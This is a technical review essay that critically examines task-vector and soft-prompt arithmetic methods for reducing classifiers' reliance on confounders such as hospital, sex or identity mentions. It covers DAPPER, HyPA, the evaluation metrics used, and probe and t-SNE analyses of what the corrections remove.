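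Accuracy was similar for all three methods. Compared with full fine-tuning, addition improved fairness for five of the seven gender groups, but for only three of the eight racial groups. No method was consistently the fairest. These results suggest that adding vectors does not systematically make a model less fair than ordinary training does, but they don't establish that it makes a model fairer.

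The trend with λ was clearer for gender. Accuracy peaked at λ = 0.2, where DPD and EOD were both high. Above 0.3, DPD and EOD fell while accuracy stayed close to that of full fine-tuning and LoRA. At the higher values of λ, DPD and EOD were lower than with either of those methods. Choosing λ by accuracy alone could therefore give one of the less fair models.

In another experiment, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues started from the fully fine-tuned model and added the vector of a single group with poor fairness scores. The effect depended on the group:

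- Adding the vector for men slightly raised accuracy, and average DPD and EOD fell steadily as λ increased. But accuracy for women remained lower, and their fairness scores did not improve consistently.
- Adding the vector for women improved accuracy for trans women, while fairness for men tended to get worse.
- Adding the vector for Asian people lowered both average gaps.
- Adding the vector for Native Americans left accuracy unchanged and increased both gaps.

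The Native American group has only 153 posts in the dataset, so its vector may be mostly noise, although the paper doesn't test this. Adding a group's vector does not reliably help that group, and one has to check the effect on every other group too.

### A bound on unfairness, and a gap in its proof

Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues also derive a limit on how unfair the combined model can be. They allow each group g its own factor λ_g and state that

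DPD ≤ U, where U = 2L · Σ |λ_g − 1| · ‖τ_g‖

Here ‖τ_g‖ is the length of group g's vector, and L limits how fast the model's score can change as its weights move. For equalised odds, the corresponding statement is

EOD ≤ EOD of the balanced model + 4√((B₀ + B₁)U)

where B₀ and B₁ limit how many negative and positive examples lie close to the decision threshold. The first bound reaches zero when every λ_g is 1, and grows faster for groups with long vectors. The paper uses it to explain why DPD and EOD fell as λ increased towards 1.

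The derivation assumes that a "balanced" model has a DPD of zero and measures how far the edited model is from it. But the paper defines the balanced model using the average of the group vectors, while the proof uses their sum. With seven groups, these are very different models, because the average corresponds to λ = 1/7, or about 0.14, and the sum to λ = 1.

There are two ways to repair the proof. If the balanced model uses the average, the bound should contain |λ_g − 1/7|, so it would be tightest near λ = 0.14 and loosen as λ rises towards 1, where the experiments found the smallest gaps. If the balanced model uses the sum, the formula needs no change, but then the explanation for why DPD falls as λ approaches 1 rests mostly on the assumption that DPD is zero at λ = 1.

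The assumption behind the balanced model matters more for confounders, because it requires the groups' data to have the same distribution apart from the attribute. Every group must therefore have the same positive rate. With two groups, that means α = 1, where there is no confounding to correct, so the bound doesn't apply to the data on which Ding tested DAPPER. The bound may also be too loose to be useful, because DPD can never exceed 1 and L could be very large for a network with billions of weights.

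None of these experiments changes the link between group and label at test time. The fall in EOD with larger λ is indirect evidence that the model would be more robust to such a change, by the argument about error rates above. A direct test could use the same classifiers and resample the same datasets to change the positive rate in each group.

### Subtracting a bias vector

*Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (2024) is closer to Ding's approach. It trains a deliberately biased version of a language model, subtracts the original weights to get a bias vector, and then moves the original model in the opposite direction. Ilharco and colleagues used the same method against toxicity, which the paper describes as an easier target than social bias.

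Making a language model express fewer stereotypes is a different problem from reducing a classifier's reliance on a confounder. There is no separate diagnosis to preserve and no positive rate for each group from which to compute α. A lower bias score after subtraction would show that the model's outputs have changed, but not whether a classifier built on the model relies less on a person's group when the link between group and label changes.

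In *Unlearning Machine Learning Bias using Task Vector Arithmetic*, Pote and Pradhan (2025) apply a similar idea to classifiers for tabular data. They presented the work as a poster at a Purdue University symposium, so the results are preliminary. Language researchers have hypothesized that bias occupies a linear subspace of word embeddings, and Pote and Pradhan ask whether something similar holds for the weights of a model trained on tabular data.

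Pote and Pradhan train TabNet, a neural network for tables, on two datasets with well-known biases. COMPAS concerns predictions of reoffending, which have disproportionately classed Black defendants as high risk. The Adult dataset concerns income, and models trained on it often underestimate women's earnings. They then continue training the model on an especially biased subset of the data, take the change in weights as the bias vector, and subtract it from the original model. They report better scores on several fairness metrics with little loss of accuracy, and call the method competitive with leading alternatives.

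Pote and Pradhan's vector, unlike Ding's, should not require anyone to choose a sign, which could matter for confounders. Ding's source model learns to predict the source, so someone has to decide whether to add or subtract its vector. Pote and Pradhan's model keeps predicting the original label, and training on the biased subset pushes it further toward the errors it already makes, so subtracting the change should reduce the bias.

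The small linear model used earlier shows another possible advantage. Suppose the original classifier computes s + b·h, where s comes from the legitimate evidence and h from the confounder. Further training on biased data might raise the weight of h by k and lower that of s by e, because the confounder is now the easier guide to the label. Subtracting λ times this change gives

(1 + λe)·s + (b − λk)·h

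Setting λ = b/k removes the confounder and slightly strengthens the legitimate evidence, whereas subtracting Ding's source vector tends to weaken that evidence. A real network may not follow this pattern, especially if the biased subset is small and the model starts to memorise it. The poster's evidence consists of fairness metrics and accuracy, which do not directly measure how the corrected classifiers perform when the link between group and outcome changes. One could test this by applying the method to Ding's texts, training each classifier further on positive texts from the source with more positives and negative texts from the other source.

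## Can the same subtraction be done on soft prompts, and does it hold up under shift?

Ding's procedures edit the model's weights, so each correction produces a different model. A soft prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so if subtraction also worked on prompts, a hospital could keep one frozen model and correct a classifier by changing only the vectors placed before each note. Sheng and colleagues tested this on five datasets, including two that Ding had also used, SHAC and hate speech. A prompt influences a model less directly than a change to its weights does, which matters when interpreting their results.

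### What prompt tuning learns

The method comes from Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) and a soft prompt of m vectors, the frozen model reads the sequence

p₁, …, p_m, x₁, …, x_n

as if the p's were words too, although they don't have to match the embedding of any real word.

On a set of language tasks, prompt tuning did worse than full fine-tuning for smaller T5 models but matched it for the largest, which has 11 billion parameters. Smaller models were also sensitive to the prompt's initial values. Random numbers did worse than the embeddings of common words, and the embeddings of the possible answers did best. For the largest model, the initial values made no difference, and even a prompt of a single vector worked well.

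Lester and colleagues also argued that a frozen model has less opportunity to memorise particular words and spurious correlations. To test this, they trained T5 to answer questions about Wikipedia articles and evaluated it on six other datasets. Prompt tuning did better than full fine-tuning on four of them, by 0.4 to 12.5 points, and worse on two, by 1.2 and 1.8 points. These results are encouraging, but the test changed the kind of text, whereas confounding shift changes the link between confounder and label.

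A frozen model may already recognise a hospital's headers, in which case the prompt only has to make the model rely on them. Chen, Huang and colleagues warn in *Do-Prompt* that prompts for models combining images and text can similarly become a shortcut for cues specific to one environment. Sheng and colleagues' results support this concern. On hate speech, classifiers with ordinarily trained prompts had slopes of 0.28 and 0.29 even after subtraction, close to the 0.33 of a classifier that uses only the confounder.

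### Subtracting a prompt's starting point

Belanec, Ostermann and colleagues (2024), in *Task Prompt Vectors*, carried task arithmetic over to prompts. With P₀ for the prompt before training and P_t for the prompt after training on task t, the task prompt vector is

τ_t = P_t − P₀

and anyone can apply it to another prompt of the same size by adding λτ_t.

The definition looks the same as for weights, but P₀ is a different kind of starting point. Pretrained weights contain what the model learned in pretraining, and everyone who uses the model shares them. A soft prompt starts from random embeddings, so two people training prompts for the same model will usually start from different embeddings. If a vector worked only with the starting point it was trained from, nobody could combine vectors from different sources.

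Belanec and colleagues therefore trained prompts from three random starting points and applied each vector to the other two. If P₀′ is the new starting point, the result is

P₀′ + (P_t − P₀) = P_t + (P₀′ − P₀)

which is the trained prompt moved by the difference between two random prompts. The test shows whether the model still works after that move. These are some of the scores (F1, which combines precision and recall):

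| Task | T5, own start | T5, other start | Llama 3.1, own start | Llama 3.1, other start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST2) | 93.8 | 93.2 | 95.9 | 96.0 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 90.8 | 83.0 | 87.7 | 88.1 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 50.3 | 63.4 | 89.7 | 89.4 |
| Question type (TREC) | 95.5 | 26.5 | 95.8 | 96.0 |

The starting point hardly mattered for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) or a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. For the much smaller T5-base, most tasks were unaffected, but accuracy on question types collapsed. Accuracy on entailment rose, but this means little because T5 had barely learned that task. The starting point may matter so little for the larger models because training moves their prompts far away from it.

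Prompts trained for the same task from different starting points did about equally well, but they didn't necessarily point in the same direction. There may therefore be many ways for a prompt to make a model recognise a hospital. The diagnosis prompt may rely on the hospital in one of these ways while the confounder vector encodes another, in which case subtracting the vector would leave much of the reliance in place.

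Belanec and colleagues tested only addition, with λ between 0 and 1, on 55 pairs of tasks. For most pairs of yes-or-no tasks, the combined prompt kept most of the accuracy on both tasks, but for some other pairs it did so on only one. They mention subtraction as a promising way to make a model unlearn a task, but leave it to future work. Perera, Trager and colleagues had already combined prompts for models of images and text in *Prompt Algebra for Task Composition* (2023). To make the combinations work better, they kept the prompts within a shared lower-dimensional space during training.

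### Adding prompts is not adding their effects

A prompt influences the rest of the text through attention. At each position, an attention head scores the positions it can read, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and averages those positions' value vectors according to their shares. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) works out what happens in prefix tuning, a close relative of prompt tuning that places trained vectors in every layer. The head's output becomes

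(1 − m) · (output from the text alone) + m · (output from the prefix alone)

where m is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) writes this share as a function of the text, since each word scores the prefix for itself.

The same formula describes a soft prompt in GPT-2, the model Sheng and colleagues used for their main results. Each position in GPT-2 attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the internal vectors of a prompt placed before the note are the same for every note. In each layer, these vectors act as a prefix.

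A prompt vector affects both its share of attention and its value, and the output depends on their product. Suppose that a head reads one prompt vector and one word, and that the word has a score and value of zero. Suppose also that adding a task vector raises the prompt's score and value by 1 each:

| Prompt | Score | Share of attention | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
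| Vector added | 1 | 73% | 1 | 0.73 |
| Vector added twice | 2 | 88% | 2 | 1.76 |
| Vector subtracted | −1 | 27% | −1 | −0.27 |

Adding the vector raises the output by 0.73, but subtracting it lowers the output by only 0.27, because subtraction also reduces the head's attention to the prompt. With other numbers, subtraction could have the larger effect. The scores also vary with the word attending to the prompt, so a λ that cancels the hospital's influence in one note may leave some of it in another.

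The formula also shows that a prompt multiplies everything that comes from the note by the same factor, 1 − m, so within that layer it can't shift the head's attention from the headers to the symptoms. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) establishes this and concludes that soft prompts are strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning. To stop a model from using the headers, a prompt has to add something that offsets their effect.

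How much this matters in practice is disputed. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes change attention patterns considerably, especially when they are long compared with the text. The two findings are compatible, since a long prefix can draw attention away from the whole text, which changes the inputs to later layers. Sheng and colleagues use a fairly long prompt, with 100 vectors before texts of at most 256 tokens. Still, *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) finds limits even in simple cases. If a model has learned to predict flips of coins with every possible bias, a soft prompt can't make it predict optimally when the coins have only two possible biases.

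### PA, LinPA and HyPA

Sheng and colleagues compare three ways of correcting a prompt. All three use the same texts twice, once with the labels and once with the confounder as the thing to predict:

- Prompt Arithmetic (PA) trains a task prompt and a confounder prompt in the ordinary way from the same starting point P₀, and combines the two vectors.
- LinPA does the same but trains both vectors by linearised fine-tuning.
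- Hybrid Prompt Arithmetic (HyPA), their proposal, trains the task prompt in the ordinary way and only the confounder vector by linearised fine-tuning.

The reason for mixing the two is that ordinary training learns the task better, while linearised training should produce vectors that interfere less with each other. HyPA works as follows:

1. Start from P₀ and train the prompt to predict the label. This gives P_t and the task vector τ_t = P_t − P₀.
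2. Replace the model with its linear approximation around P_t, which is f(x; P_t) + τ·g(x), where the gradient g(x) now concerns the numbers in the prompt instead of the weights. Starting from τ = 0, train τ to predict the confounder. This gives τ_c.
3. Run the ordinary model with the prompt P_debias = P₀ + τ_t + λτ_c.

Since P₀ + τ_t equals P_t, the last formula adds λτ_c to the trained task prompt. Because the term is added, if Z=1 shares its label word with a positive answer, cancelling the reliance requires a negative λ after training at α = 5 and a positive λ after training at α = 0.2.

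HyPA's confounder training starts from P_t, which has a consequence that PA avoids. In the small linear model, the task prompt makes the classifier compute s + b·h, where s comes from the symptoms and h from the traces of the hospital. To turn this into a pure hospital classifier, K·h, training has to add (K − b)·h and also remove s. Moving the prompt by λ times this change gives

(1 − λ)·s + (b + λ(K − b))·h

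With K = 4 and b = 1.61, as in the worked example for α = 5, the hospital's contribution disappears at λ = −0.67, where the symptoms have 1.67 times their original weight. With the same K and α = 0.2, b is −1.61, and the hospital's contribution disappears at λ = 0.29, where the symptoms have 0.71 times their original weight. Since noise matters more when the signal from the symptoms is weaker, HyPA should gain more after training at α = 5. In the experiments it gained more after training at α = 0.2, so other effects must be larger than this one.

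### Five datasets with a strong confounder

The main experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Sheng and colleagues trained each prompt for 100 passes through the data and repeated everything with five random seeds. The datasets were:

| Dataset | Label | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| SHAC | Drug abuse | Hospital system |
| MIMIC | Death or discharge | Patient's sex |
| Hate speech | Hate speech | Generated text or forum posts |
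| Civil Comments | Toxic comment | Mention of Black identity |
| Amazon Reviews | Positive or negative review | Apparel or other products |

The training and test sets for each dataset were sampled so that half the labels were positive and half the texts came from each confounder group. Random guessing would therefore give an AUPRC of 0.5 on every test set. This balance makes the test sets comparable with each other, but they differ from the original data, in which only 14% of MIMIC patients and 8% of Civil Comments were positive.

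The training α was 0.2 or 5, two of the values that Ding used. But because these training sets are balanced, the odds of a positive label differ between the groups by a factor of 25 instead of 9, which makes the confounder much more useful to the model for predicting the label.

They chose λ on held-out texts with the training α, because in practice nobody knows the future α. This avoids the flaw in Ding's "optimal" λ, which was chosen using the test results. They computed AUPRC separately for each confounder group and picked the λ with the best score in the weaker group, the one with fewer positives.

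The rule may give little guidance on which λ to choose. In the idealised worked example, subtraction doesn't change the ranking within a hospital, so the AUPRC of a single group would be the same for every λ. Real notes differ in how clearly they reveal the hospital, so the AUPRC should help somewhat, but perhaps not much. On SHAC at α = 5, choosing λ on the test data instead cut the standard deviation of HyPA's reciprocal-α score across seeds from 0.20 to 0.11.

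### Two summary scores that measure nearly the same thing

Because a useless model can have a flat slope, Sheng and colleagues add two measures that are meant to capture performance and robustness together. The area under the shift curve (AUSC) is the average AUPRC over the range of test α:

AUSC = average of AUPRC(α), with α evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale

The Adjusted Integral starts from the AUPRC at the training α, written s_ID, and combines two penalties:

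Adjusted Integral = average of |s_ID − AUPRC(α)| + (1 − s_ID)

The average is larger when a classifier's score changes more with α, and 1 − s_ID is larger when the classifier does badly even without a shift, so lower is better.

The Adjusted Integral and AUSC are closely related. If the classifier scores highest at the training α, the absolute value bars can be removed, the two s_ID terms cancel, and the Adjusted Integral equals 1 − AUSC. Otherwise, it exceeds 1 − AUSC by twice the average amount by which AUPRC rises above s_ID. For PA and HyPA, the printed Adjusted Integral is within 0.008 of 1 − AUSC in all twenty results, so a method that does better on both measures has not earned two independent wins.

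Nor does either say much about robustness. Suppose that the test values of α run from 0.1 to 10, as in the toolkit that Sheng and colleagues used to build the datasets, and take two classifiers trained at α = 5:

| | AUPRC at α = 10 | AUPRC at α = 0.1 | Slope | AUSC | Adjusted Integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the confounder | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Relies on it | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

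When AUPRC follows a straight line over a range symmetric around α = 1, its average equals the score at α = 1, whatever the slope. The average can expose a classifier that has learned nothing, but seeing whether a classifier has stopped relying on the confounder requires the slope and the score at the reciprocal α.

### HyPA against the other two

The table gives the mean over the five seeds:

| Dataset | Training α | PA, reciprocal α | LinPA, reciprocal α | HyPA, reciprocal α | PA, AUSC | LinPA, AUSC | HyPA, AUSC |
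|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | 0.2 | 0.864 | 0.610 | 0.919 | 0.915 | 0.662 | 0.933 |
| | 5 | 0.581 | 0.667 | 0.654 | 0.721 | 0.651 | 0.751 |
| MIMIC | 0.2 | 0.413 | 0.511 | 0.443 | 0.565 | 0.526 | 0.567 |
| | 5 | 0.451 | 0.518 | 0.509 | 0.550 | 0.526 | 0.546 |
| Hate speech | 0.2 | 0.453 | 0.454 | 0.656 | 0.666 | 0.595 | 0.746 |
| | 5 | 0.497 | 0.560 | 0.532 | 0.624 | 0.578 | 0.651 |
| Civil Comments | 0.2 | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0.788 | 0.748 | 0.552 | 0.847 |
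| | 5 | 0.706 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.815 | 0.614 | 0.830 |
| Amazon Reviews | 0.2 | 0.951 | 0.854 | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.863 | 0.973 |
| | 5 | 0.957 | 0.869 | 0.978 | 0.972 | 0.868 | 0.980 |

HyPA has the best score at the reciprocal α in six of the ten settings, and LinPA in the other four. Two of LinPA's wins are on MIMIC, where it scores barely above chance. The other two are on SHAC and hate speech at α = 5, where its lead over HyPA is small compared with the variation between seeds. HyPA also has the best Adjusted Integral and AUSC in the same nine of the ten settings.

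HyPA does better than PA in almost every comparison, though not quite "across metrics and configurations", as Sheng and colleagues write. It has a higher score at the reciprocal α and a flatter slope in all ten settings. PA is slightly ahead only on MIMIC at α = 5, on AUSC (0.550 to 0.546) and the Adjusted Integral (0.452 to 0.455). These margins are far too small to show that PA is better there, but they don't support a consistent gain for HyPA either.

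HyPA helps more after training at α = 0.2 than at α = 5. At the reciprocal α, it raises the average score from 0.643 to 0.755 in the first case and from 0.638 to 0.685 in the second. More than half of the improvement across all ten settings comes from Civil Comments and hate speech after training at α = 0.2. Swapping the names of the two groups turns one α into the other, so the difference in gains must come from asymmetries between the groups, differences between their texts, or how the label words pair up with the confounder's values.

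Some of the means are also uncertain. On SHAC at α = 5, HyPA's score at the reciprocal α has a mean of 0.654 and a standard deviation of 0.200, so one training run can be good and the next close to chance. On hate speech at the same α, the standard deviation is 0.178. By a rough calculation from these figures, HyPA's lead over PA is more than twice its standard error in five of the ten settings: SHAC and hate speech at α = 0.2, Amazon Reviews at α = 5, and Civil Comments at both values of α. Each of the other five leads could be luck on its own, but luck is unlikely to explain why HyPA leads in every setting.

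LinPA has the flattest slope in six settings and HyPA in four, but on Civil Comments, as on MIMIC, LinPA's slope is flat because it has learned so little. On Civil Comments at α = 0.2, LinPA has a slope of 0.029 and an average AUPRC of only 0.552, compared with a slope of 0.073 and an average AUPRC of 0.847 for HyPA.

On MIMIC, no method clearly beats chance at the reciprocal α. PA and HyPA average slightly above chance, at 0.55 to 0.57, but this is not good evidence that the prompts learned anything about mortality. A classifier that ranked patients by sex alone would have an AUSC of about 0.545 over test values of α from 0.1 to 10, because it gains more when the link between sex and mortality matches its ranking than it loses when the link is reversed. The 256-token limit may be part of the problem, since it cuts off most of a long clinical record.

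Sheng and colleagues also compared error rates between the two confounder groups at the reciprocal α. They measured the gaps in the share of positives found and the share of negatives wrongly flagged, which are the two gaps used to compute the equalised odds difference. Both gaps were smaller for HyPA than for PA or LinPA on all five datasets. This agrees with the slopes, which are flatter for HyPA than for PA. It is also some evidence that HyPA is more robust than LinPA, even though LinPA's slopes are often flatter. The slopes are based on AUPRC, which depends only on the ranking, while the gaps depend on the yes-or-no answers.

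### The missing comparison with an uncorrected prompt

These comparisons are all between one kind of arithmetic and another. None of the paper's tables gives results for the uncorrected task prompt (λ = 0). HyPA's lead over PA could mean that HyPA removes more of the reliance on the confounder, or that it damages the classifier less than PA does. Such damage can be severe, as it was for Llama 2 on SHAC in Ding's experiments.

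The comparison would have taken almost no extra work, because PA and HyPA both train P_t from P₀ in the ordinary way before any arithmetic begins. One extra row in the table, for P_t, could have served as the baseline for both.

The nearest substitute is Ding's set of uncorrected models, scored on some of the same data at the reciprocal α:

| | SHAC, α = 0.2 | SHAC, α = 5 | Hate speech, α = 0.2 | Hate speech, α = 5 |
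|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, uncorrected | 0.909 | 0.818 | 0.580 | 0.491 |
| Llama 2, uncorrected | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| GPT-2 with HyPA | 0.919 | 0.654 | 0.656 | 0.532 |

Uncorrected RoBERTa, which is about the same size as GPT-2, does about as well as HyPA on SHAC at α = 0.2 and much better at α = 5, but HyPA does better on hate speech. Uncorrected Llama 2 beats HyPA everywhere. The comparison is unfair to HyPA in one respect, because Ding's training data had weaker confounding, and the two studies also differ in sampling and training. Still, HyPA's scores are within the range that uncorrected models can reach, so we can't conclude from them alone that the arithmetic helped.

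There is indirect evidence that the subtraction helped on Civil Comments. As Sheng and colleagues increase λ from 0, the internal representations of the two confounder groups start to overlap, so the edit affects how the model handles the confounder. This overlap doesn't measure how much AUPRC improved.

### What changes the result

Sheng and colleagues tried prompts of 50, 100 and 150 vectors. Longer prompts helped on some datasets but made no difference or hurt performance on others. This fits Lester and colleagues' finding that prompts longer than 20 vectors brought only small gains in ordinary prompt tuning.

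The point around which HyPA linearises the model mattered more. When Sheng and colleagues trained the confounder vector around the initial prompt P₀ instead of P_t, the Adjusted Integral got worse in most settings. Scores at the reciprocal α fell in every setting, though scores at the training α sometimes improved. MIMIC was again the exception, as its Adjusted Integral was better with P₀. They suggest that where task and confounder are strongly entangled, a vector trained from P₀ picks up less of the task and so has less effect on it, whether helpful or harmful. They call this explanation preliminary, and MIMIC is a poor test of it because the scores there are so close to chance.

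The experiment also helps to separate the two changes that distinguish HyPA from PA:

| Confounder vector | Trained from P₀ | Trained from P_t |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | PA | Missing |
| Linearised training | Tested as a variant | HyPA |

Moving from P₀ to P_t clearly helps when the training is linearised. There are no results for ordinary training from P_t, so we can't tell whether this simpler method would work just as well. It resembles what Pote and Pradhan did when they continued to train an existing classifier to obtain their bias vector.

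The last experiment changed the model. Sheng and colleagues applied PA and HyPA to three sizes of Qwen3, a newer family of language models, on SHAC and hate speech. The table averages the four settings and adds the GPT-2 averages from the main results for the same settings:

| Model | PA, average AUPRC | HyPA, average AUPRC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 0.732 | 0.770 | +0.039 |
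| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.818 | 0.843 | +0.026 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.807 | 0.845 | +0.038 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.913 | 0.912 | −0.001 |

HyPA's advantage over PA nearly disappears at 8 billion parameters, where its Adjusted Integral is 0.8% better, compared with 15% and 20% for the two smaller Qwen models. Sheng and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or depth, or the fixed prompt length, could explain the pattern.

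It also fits a broader tendency in research on prompts. Lester and colleagues found that a prompt's starting point and length stopped mattering for their largest model, and Belanec and colleagues found that moving a vector to a new starting point could ruin a small model's accuracy but not that of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A large model may also be less sensitive to whether the confounder vector comes from ordinary or linearised training. Alternatively, the task prompt for Qwen3-8B may rely so little on the confounder that neither method has much to correct. The uncorrected prompt's score would distinguish between these explanations. If it were about 0.91, the subtraction would not be helping the largest model, but if it were much lower, PA would be enough at that size without HyPA's extra steps.

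Choosing a larger model made more difference than choosing HyPA over PA. Going from GPT-2 to Qwen3-8B raised the average for PA by 0.18, several times what HyPA added for any model. But these results come from only two datasets, and Qwen3-8B may have done so well partly because both are relatively easy for a model of its size. The small model failed on MIMIC, where a larger one might have learned enough about predicting mortality for the correction to leave some of that ability intact.

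## Is the confounder erased or only kept from affecting the answer?

A soft prompt can't delete anything from a model's weights, because prompt tuning leaves them fixed. Without the prompt, the model recognises a hospital as well as it did before. But a prompt can change the activations, the internal vectors the model computes for each note. HyPA, the prompt correction that Sheng and colleagues propose, could reduce reliance on the hospital in two ways. The activations might contain less information about the hospital, or they might contain as much as before but with less effect on the answer. Subtraction in the weights could also work in either way.

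### Sensitivity and probe accuracy

Sheng and colleagues use two measurements to tell these apart. Both start from h, the vector from which the output layer computes the logits for a note. The output layer has one vector for each label word, and the difference between the two gives the task direction, W_task. The confounder direction is the difference between the groups' average activations:

v_conf = (average h when Z=1) − (average h when Z=0)

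Sensitivity is the size of the confounder direction's projection onto the task direction:

sensitivity = |W_task · v_conf|

Since W_task · h is the log-odds of the answer, sensitivity is simply the gap between the two groups' average log-odds.

The other measurement is the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier that Sheng and colleagues train to predict the confounder from h. They first reduce h to its top 50 principal components, the directions in which it varies most.

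A two-dimensional example shows how the measurements can disagree. Let the first number in h be the log-odds of the diagnosis, and let the second record only the hospital, with 3 for Hospital B and −3 for Hospital A. The uncorrected classifier is the earlier one that computes c + 1.61·Z, with c = 1 for positive notes and −1 for negative ones. All four kinds of note are equally common:

| | Uncorrected | Cancelled | Erased | Damaged |
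|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital B, positive | (2.61, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Hospital B, negative | (0.61, 3) | (−1, 3) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Hospital A, positive | (−0.61, −3) | (1, −3) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Hospital A, negative | (−2.61, −3) | (−1, −3) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Sensitivity | 3.22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probe accuracy | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Log-odds gap, positive minus negative | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

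In the "cancelled" column, the hospital has no effect on the answer, but a probe can still identify the hospital perfectly from the second number. In the last two columns, one classifier is ideal and the other is useless, but they have the same sensitivity and probe accuracy and differ only in the gap between positive and negative notes.

The test α also affects both measurements. If α were 5 instead of 1, the "erased" classifier would have a sensitivity of 1.33 because Hospital B would have more positive notes, and a probe could predict the hospital correctly 83% of the time from the diagnosis alone. Sheng and colleagues keep the test α fixed while they vary λ, so the mix of notes doesn't cause the changes they observe. But sensitivity also falls if an edit shrinks every logit by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of notes unchanged.

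### What the measurements found on five datasets

On SHAC and hate speech, the probe identified the source accurately at every λ, while sensitivity fell at extreme λ. Sheng and colleagues call this a "blocking-like" effect, and it resembles the "cancelled" column. On MIMIC, where the confounder is the patient's sex, sensitivity and probe accuracy both fell substantially at extreme λ. They consider this more consistent with removal. Results on Civil Comments and Amazon Reviews were in between. They conclude that HyPA works by a mix of the two effects that varies by dataset, but acknowledge that their analysis does not uniquely identify the mechanism.

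The result for SHAC and hate speech is firmer, because a successful probe proves that the information is there. A probe can fail even when the information is present. For example, suppose Hospital B's notes were split evenly between 3 and −3 on the second axis and Hospital A's were all at 0. No single cut-off would identify the hospital correctly more than 75% of the time, but squaring the number would identify it every time. Reducing h to 50 components could also discard a direction that reveals the confounder if h varies little along it.

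It is also unclear how much the results at extreme λ apply to the corrected classifiers in the main experiments. Sheng and colleagues used held-out texts to choose λ for those classifiers, and they may have chosen a value at which neither measurement had changed much.

### Why overlapping plots can mislead

Sheng and colleagues also plotted the activations with t-SNE, a method that arranges points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay close together. For Civil Comments, comments that mention Black identity formed a separate cluster from the rest at λ = 0, and the two clusters blended as λ rose to 0.8. The groups blended most in datasets where they started out well separated, such as MIMIC and hate speech.

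On hate speech, the two sources blended in the plot, but the probe could still distinguish them. This can happen because t-SNE depends on distances across all 50 components, whereas a probe can use a single direction along which the sources differ. Suppose two groups have a standard deviation of one unit in each of 50 directions, and their averages differ by three units in only one of them. Two texts from the same group are typically 10 units apart and two from different groups 10.4, so the groups would overlap heavily in a plot. A linear probe could still identify the group 93% of the time.

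Ding used t-SNE on RoBERTa classifiers trained with methods meant to make the two sources look alike inside the model. One of these, MMD, penalises the distance between the sources' average activations, and another, DANN, trains the model to keep a second classifier from predicting the source. On SHAC, the sources overlapped under MMD, and the slopes were only 0.007 and 0.004. Under DANN, the sources were clearly separated, and the slopes were 0.290 and 0.310. The other datasets had a similar pattern.

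In Ding's comparison, classifiers that separated the sources better also relied on the source more. But the probes on SHAC and hate speech show that separation alone doesn't prove reliance, and Ding warns that t-SNE simplifies the activations and can mislead.

### Removal or damage on MIMIC?

The drop in both measurements on MIMIC fits both the "erased" and "damaged" columns of the example. A large enough change to the prompt could push the activations so far from their usual range that the model loses all kinds of information, including the patient's sex.

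The usual way to rule out damage is to check that the classifier still performs its task. That check is weak on MIMIC because the classifier predicted death little better than chance to begin with, so damage could hardly lower its performance.

Theory gives some reason to expect selective removal. Zeng and colleagues prove that subtracting one task vector hardly affects the loss on another task if the two tasks' vectors are nearly at right angles. But the proof requires the changes to be small, so the result may not hold at an extreme λ. It also applies to weights rather than soft prompts. Finally, Sheng and colleagues suspect that mortality and sex are strongly entangled on MIMIC, which would make their vectors less likely to be nearly at right angles.

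A better test would also train probes on the same activations to predict things unrelated to the edit, such as the type of note or the patient's age group. If the removal is selective, these probes should remain as accurate as before. One could also adapt the random-vector control of Ilharco and colleagues by adding a random change to the prompt of the same size as the edit. If the random change made the patient's sex equally hard to detect, general damage would be the likelier explanation. Without such tests, the MIMIC result is weak evidence that subtraction can erase a confounder.

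### Which words affect the answer

Ding studied the inputs instead of the activations, using SHAP, a method from game theory that divides credit for a prediction among the tokens of a text. The classifier was a RoBERTa model trained to detect distorted thinking at α = 5, a setting in which DAPPER improved robustness. Ding compared it before and after subtraction at λ = 1 on 500 texts from each of the dataset's two sources, the hallucination study and the text-message intervention. These are some of the average SHAP values, where a positive number pushes the prediction towards "distorted":

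| Token | Hallucinations, before | Hallucinations, after | Text messages, before | Text messages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okay | −0.41 | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| Yeah | −0.40 | −0.16 | −0.27 | −0.09 |
| Hi | −0.26 | −0.15 | −0.37 | −0.11 |
| distressed | +0.23 | +0.13 | +0.31 | Not in top 30 |

Before subtraction, "Okay" was the most important token in the hallucination study but ranked 20th in the text messages. Afterwards, it ranked second in the hallucination study and first in the text messages. Ding takes this as evidence that the corrected classifier uses shared features more evenly across the two sources.

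The full rankings support this less well. The number of tokens that both sources had in their top 30 fell from five to four, although Ding points out that variants of "thank" also appear. "Yeah" went from 2nd and 15th place to 1st and 13th, so the gap barely narrowed, and "Hi" was four places apart both before and after. The lists also include fragments such as "ocation" and a misspelling of "recognize", which probably occur in very few texts, so the rankings are likely noisy.

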